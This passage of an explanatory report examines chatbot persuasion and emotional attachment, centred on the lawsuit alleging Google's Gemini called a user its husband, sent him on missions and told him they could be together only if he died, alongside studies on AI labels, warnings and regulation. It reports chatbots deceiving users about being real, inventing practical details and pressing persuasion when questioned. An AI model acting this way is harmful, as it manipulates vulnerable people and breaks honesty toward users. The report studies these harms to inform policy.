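Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide in early October. His father sued Google in March 2026. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) draws on the complaint and on chat transcripts, which fill 2,000 printed pages.

Gavalas first talked to Gemini about trouble in his marriage, and it responded sympathetically. He started using its voice version, told it it was "way too real", and named it Xia. According to the suit, Gemini called him its husband and described "a love built for eternity". It allegedly told him it needed a robotic body and sent him to a storage facility near Miami airport to intercept a truck carrying one. He told the chatbot he had gone there armed with knives, but no truck came. After another mission failed, according to the suit, Gemini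 told him they could be together only if he died. In the transcripts, he repeatedly expressed fear and worried about his family, but the chatbot continued the story.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". Jargon found several reminders in the transcripts that he was role-playing with a language model, but the scenario resumed each time. The final conversation also included a couple of referrals to help. A Google representative described the exchanges to the Miami Herald as fantasy role-playing, but the suit quotes Gemini answering "No" when Gavalas asked whether it was a role-playing experience.

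His father says he had no known mental health problems, though *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the family's lawyer saying that he was having a hard time and going through a divorce.

MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports that Google asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims concern what the chatbot said rather than its design, and so raise free-speech problems. The plaintiffs answered in June that Gemini's outputs are not speech, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). These arguments leave open whether Gemini caused the death.

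### What a case can show

One well-documented case can disprove a claim that something never happens. These cases show that people can act on a chatbot's declarations of love even after being told that it is a machine. Chail, Wongbandue and Gavalas all did so. Sarai had told Chail that it was a robot, Wongbandue's screen had displayed the letters "AI", and Gemini had reminded Gavalas that it was a machine.

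Cases also show how one step led to another. These four suggest a kind of influence that the experiments on tone did not test. In those experiments, a warm chatbot argued about a subject unrelated to its relationship with the user, such as flood barriers. In at least three of the cases, the relationship itself was a reason to act. Wongbandue wanted to meet Billie, Chail expected to join Sarai after death, and Gavalas, according to the suit, tried to get Xia a body and then tried to join it.

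The cases are therefore compatible with the finding that a friendly tone does little to change opinions. A chatbot that declared its love for Daniel might fail to persuade him to choose a fixed tariff but still persuade him to take a train to meet it. However, in at least two cases the chatbot also made false claims about practical details, such as Billie's address and the truck that Gavalas went to meet, so we can't tell whether affection alone would have been enough.

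### How often it happens, and whether the chatbot was the cause

These cases became public through an arrest, two lawsuits and a family that gave a transcript to a reporter. People are unlikely to sue over a chatbot's "I love you" if no harm followed, and someone whose companion talked them out of suicide is unlikely to make the news. Other harmful cases may go unnoticed. Wongbandue's family learned about Billie only when they opened his Messenger account, and Gavalas's father found the chat logs about two weeks after his son's death. An estimate of how common such events are, if based on known cases, could therefore be far too high or far too low.

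It is also hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people confide in chatbots, and that 14 in every 100,000 people like them would die by suicide in a year without chatbots. If chatbots had no effect, 1,400 of these users would still die by suicide that year, and many would leave conversations for their relatives to find. The number would be 1,540 if chatbots raised the risk by a tenth and 1,260 if they lowered it by a tenth. Families could come forward with distressing transcripts in all three cases, so distinguishing the cases requires comparing these users with similar people who didn't use chatbots.

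All four people had difficulties before or during their use of the chatbot, and such difficulties can both draw someone to a chatbot and lead to harm in ways that don't involve it. The chatbot could still have made a difference, since a false address is most dangerous to someone too confused to doubt it. Someone without a diagnosis may also have been unwell. Chail told a nurse after his arrest that he had never had a diagnosis, but Hilliard concluded that he had become psychotic, possibly as early as September.

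The answer also depends on which event we are trying to explain. Wongbandue would almost certainly not have set out that evening without the chatbot, because it had invited him and given him the address, but his fall was an accident that could have happened on the way to see a real friend. Chail already had a plan and a weapon, so Sarai is more likely to have affected his resolve or timing than his choice of target. The public evidence doesn't support even such rough judgements about the two suicides.

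### What full transcripts add

A full transcript shows who introduced an idea and what came before it. If Horwitz had quoted only the chatbot's offer to travel to New Jersey, readers would not know that Wongbandue had suggested a visit first. Quoting only that suggestion would have left out that the chatbot had turned the conversation romantic.

Selective quotation is a bigger problem when the log runs to 2,000 pages, as in the Gavalas case, because both sides can find lines that support them. Someone with the whole log could count the reminders that Gemini was an AI, see how soon the story resumed after each one, and check whether Gavalas or the chatbot restarted it. The last check matters because returning to a romance when the user insists is a different fault from drawing a reluctant user back. Moore and colleagues read chat logs in this systematic way.

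A developer could also replay the user's messages to a less affectionate version of the same model and compare the replies. This would show, for example, whether the less affectionate version also claimed to be real. But the comparison is reliable only for one reply at a time, because a different reply would have led the user to write something different next.

Even a complete chat log shows only part of a person's life. Chail's conversations with Sarai covered barely three weeks, and the evidence that his plan predated them came from job applications, internet searches, the purchase of the crossbow and what he told psychiatrists.

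## Labels, warnings, developers' limits and laws

Lawmakers still favour reminding users that they are talking to a machine, although such reminders did not stop Chail, Wongbandue or Gavalas. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that legislators in nearly every American state have introduced bills on chatbot safety over the past two years. Most of the bills rely on disclosure and regular reminders rather than restricting manipulative design.

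### Telling people that it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the interval rules out a difference of more than 2 points either way.

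Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed an AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label, but both groups changed their opinions just as much. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual arguments may be credible whoever supplies them, and that labels might reduce persuasion more when messages sound personal and human. If so, labels would be more useful for companion apps than for policy arguments, but the experiment didn't include any personal messages.

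Some earlier studies had seemed more encouraging. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive, or liked vaccine messages less, when a label attributed them to an AI. But people's opinions of a message can differ from its effect on them. In another study the survey covers, people thought an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

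Labelling the chatbot as AI made no difference in a live chat either. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested the European Union's label design for AI content, shown on a card before the conversation and a banner during it. The chatbot moved attitudes by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. The label was probably redundant, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI. Almost 30% of those shown no label remembered seeing one.

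### Why people argue less with a machine

People might even be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking with another participant and others with an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more.

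Tomaino explains this by what people expect to gain from arguing. They find it satisfying to change another person's mind, but they don't bother arguing with an AI because they think its position is fixed. Arguing also makes people harder to persuade, because each rebuttal makes them think of another reason for what they already believe. Daniel, for example, would have three reasons to keep his variable tariff after defending it three times.

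The researchers tested this explanation by changing the incentive to argue. When they told people that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. When people received a message they could not reply to, the AI lost its advantage, which fits the null result that Gallegos and colleagues found with written messages.

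Other evidence on conversations is less clear. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a study in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. People may defend a conspiracy theory against anyone but treat a debate about exercise partly as a game, which they enjoy less against a machine. Stanford University (2025) describes research in which attributing a political message to AI made people more open to the other side, though people can be open to a view without adopting it.

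A notice that says "you are talking to an AI" should have very little effect on most users, who already know because they opened the app themselves. It could matter to people who would otherwise take the chatbot for a person, like the users in the secret Reddit experiment. If Tomaino is right, the notice might make them argue less and agree more, unless it made them leave. They should still be told, as a matter of honesty, but the experiments give little reason to expect the notice to protect anyone's opinions.

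### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A third group in the live-chat experiment saw the same AI label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot moved this group by 6.3 points, about half as much as it moved the other groups. This group also said they had argued back more, and rated the chatbot as more manipulative and 5 points colder.

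Tomaino's explanation would predict this, but the researchers asked about arguing back only after people had given their final opinion, so they can't show that arguing back caused the resistance. A larger problem is that the card revealed several things at once. Learning that a chatbot has orders to conceal its aim may put people off more than the aim does, and a company would be unlikely to include that in its own notice. A notice such as "This assistant may recommend our partners' products" could have a much weaker effect.

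A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive even when it doesn't reveal the chatbot's aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had people read a short paragraph before a political conversation with a chatbot. The paragraph explained that language models can be biased or selective and that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by an estimated 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Adding to the warning which position the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

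The 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. The warnings reduced opinion change by an average of 2.1 points, only a quarter of the 8.4 points that opinions moved in the control groups. This calculation weights the topics differently from the one that gave 48%. However, the 8.4 points probably include some change that the chatbot didn't cause, because it usually argued against people's initial answers, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. Excluding that change would increase the share that the warnings removed.

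The warning did not detectably lower people's trust in AI in general, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A warning that halves the effect of propaganda might also halve the effect of a chatbot correcting a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand leave that question for later work.

Warnings have failed in other settings. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an AI that suggested how to complete their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not help. In the sponsored-book experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a warning and labels made little difference. People choosing an investment fund also did no better when they knew the adviser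 had a conflict of interest.

One possible reason is that warnings work when people can argue back. In a political conversation, a person who has read the warning can respond using what they already know. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase is partly writing the argument themselves and has no opponent to answer. Shoppers who know that the chatbot is biased still depend on it for information about 5,000 books. If this is right, warnings will protect people least when they rely on a chatbot for information, which is how most people use one.

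### Teaching people and getting them to check

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people how these systems work. Some participants acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, and then chose the replies that a reward model would score highest. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them without giving a reason, or recommended a hotel.

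The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of giving in after the video would have about a 37% chance after the tutorial, though with only 274 participants the true figure for the tutorial could be anywhere from 25% to almost 50%. The tutorial also raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but the higher scores did not explain the resistance. It made people less likely to be persuaded by the charity as well as by the swindler. Among people who paid anything, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the swindler. This may not reflect better judgement, because the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, so the groups are no longer random.

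People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI are not necessarily safer. In the Harborview experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that participants who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more but did not trust it more. These participants may have been confident that they would notice an error.

Another approach is to get people to check the AI's answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages, using law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. Both interventions made people less likely to adopt the model's estimate outright. But the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes three interventions that sometimes reduced overreliance but generally failed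 to produce appropriate reliance. Some participants even became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately. The review also covers an experiment in which explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, while citing sources was associated with people accepting fewer wrong answers.

Checking with the chatbot may be worse than not checking. MIT Sloan reports a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which clothing brand a fictitious company should invest in. When they questioned its suggestions, it often responded with more persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". If Daniel asks "Are you sure?" and gets six more reasons to fix his tariff, he has more claims but no independent evidence. A search engine helps only people who use it, and in the quiz experiment Yazan and colleagues found that whether people did so depended mainly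 on how much they already trusted chatbots.

### Limits on what the chatbot does

Developers can also restrict the chatbot, so that users don't have to be vigilant. The best-tested limit is the one Hackenburg and colleagues put on the length and speed of the AI's messages. It made the AI less persuasive, but it involved a wait of a minute and a half before each reply, which nobody has proposed for an actual chatbot. People also rated the slower AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human, so a rule meant to weaken persuasion could make a companion chatbot more lifelike.

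Nobody appears to have tested a ban on affectionate language as a safeguard. The closest evidence comes from the month-long steering trial, where people who used colder versions of the model were less sad at parting. A rule that removed only sentences such as "I missed you" might have a smaller effect, because the model could still flatter people just as much.

Limits on session length have not been tested this way either. OpenAI added reminders to take a break to ChatGPT in August 2025, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November, after capping them at two hours a day. To find out whether a cap works, a researcher would have to assign it at random and measure attachment, sleep and contact with friends some weeks later. Users who reach the cap might move to another app. A cap might also make the remaining time feel more precious, so people would want the chatbot more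 even as they used it less.

### How developers treat persuasion as a risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the severe dangers the company tests for before releasing a model. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion a medium risk. In April 2025 the company removed the category, so a model's persuasive power could no longer delay its release under the framework. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

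There is a case for that decision, since the framework concerns catastrophes and a shift of a few points on an attitude scale isn't one. But a ban on campaigning doesn't address a chatbot that sways people when no campaign is using it. OpenAI has since paid more attention to attachment, and said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm at scale as a likely result. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro, the model in its nine manipulation experiments, had not reached it. The definition doesn't specify how much people's beliefs or behaviour must change, or how many people must be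 affected, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when a model had reached the threshold. It also doesn't obviously cover a companion chatbot that makes individual users dependent, because it concerns misuse at scale.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024 acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough for the company to make commitments about it. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses to influence people. This rule covers ordinary conversations, unlike a threshold for catastrophic risks, but it works only if training has made the model follow it. Developers revise their policies often, so these positions may have changed since they were published.

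### What the law requires

The main rules differ in whether they require a notice or restrict the influence itself.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of age, disability or poverty, where they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm |
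| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must tell users that they are AI, unless it is obvious |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | A notice at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human, and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A notice if users could mistake the companion for a person, a suicide-prevention procedure, and for known minors a reminder every three hours to take a break |
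| China's measures on human-like AI services | Draft from December 2025; a final version appears to have applied since July 2026 | The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and prohibited emotional manipulation and obstructing users who want to leave |

Article 5 comes closest to researchers' definition of manipulation, but its ban is narrow. A regulator must show that the technique seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that it led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm followed or was likely. A chatbot that tells Daniel it keeps thinking about him in his cold flat may well be manipulative, but if he then signs a contract that costs him £40 too much, the harm is probably too small for the ban to apply.

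The notices in New York and California have the same weakness as the AI label. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing doesn't change how they respond. Most conversations also end before the first reminder, which comes after three hours. The suicide-prevention procedures may do more good, but they deal with users in crisis rather than with the chatbot's influence.

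Of these rules, only China's draft directly addresses the farewell. Under a strict reading, it would prohibit a companion from pleading with a user to stay. It less clearly covers "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the most effective reply in the farewell experiment.

None of the rules in the table requires a chatbot to disclose what its operator has told it to promote, although the evidence is strongest for that kind of notice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* suggests borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to identify advertisements and name their sponsors. Those rules don't cover chatbots.

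Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. Their results on basic income fit this argument, but the shopping results fit it less well, since even the chatbot that hid its aim steered many readers to sponsored books. A rule about disclosing intent would matter most in cases like this, where users can't see the chatbot's instructions and the company has a reason not to disclose them. Regulators would therefore need the power to inspect those instructions.
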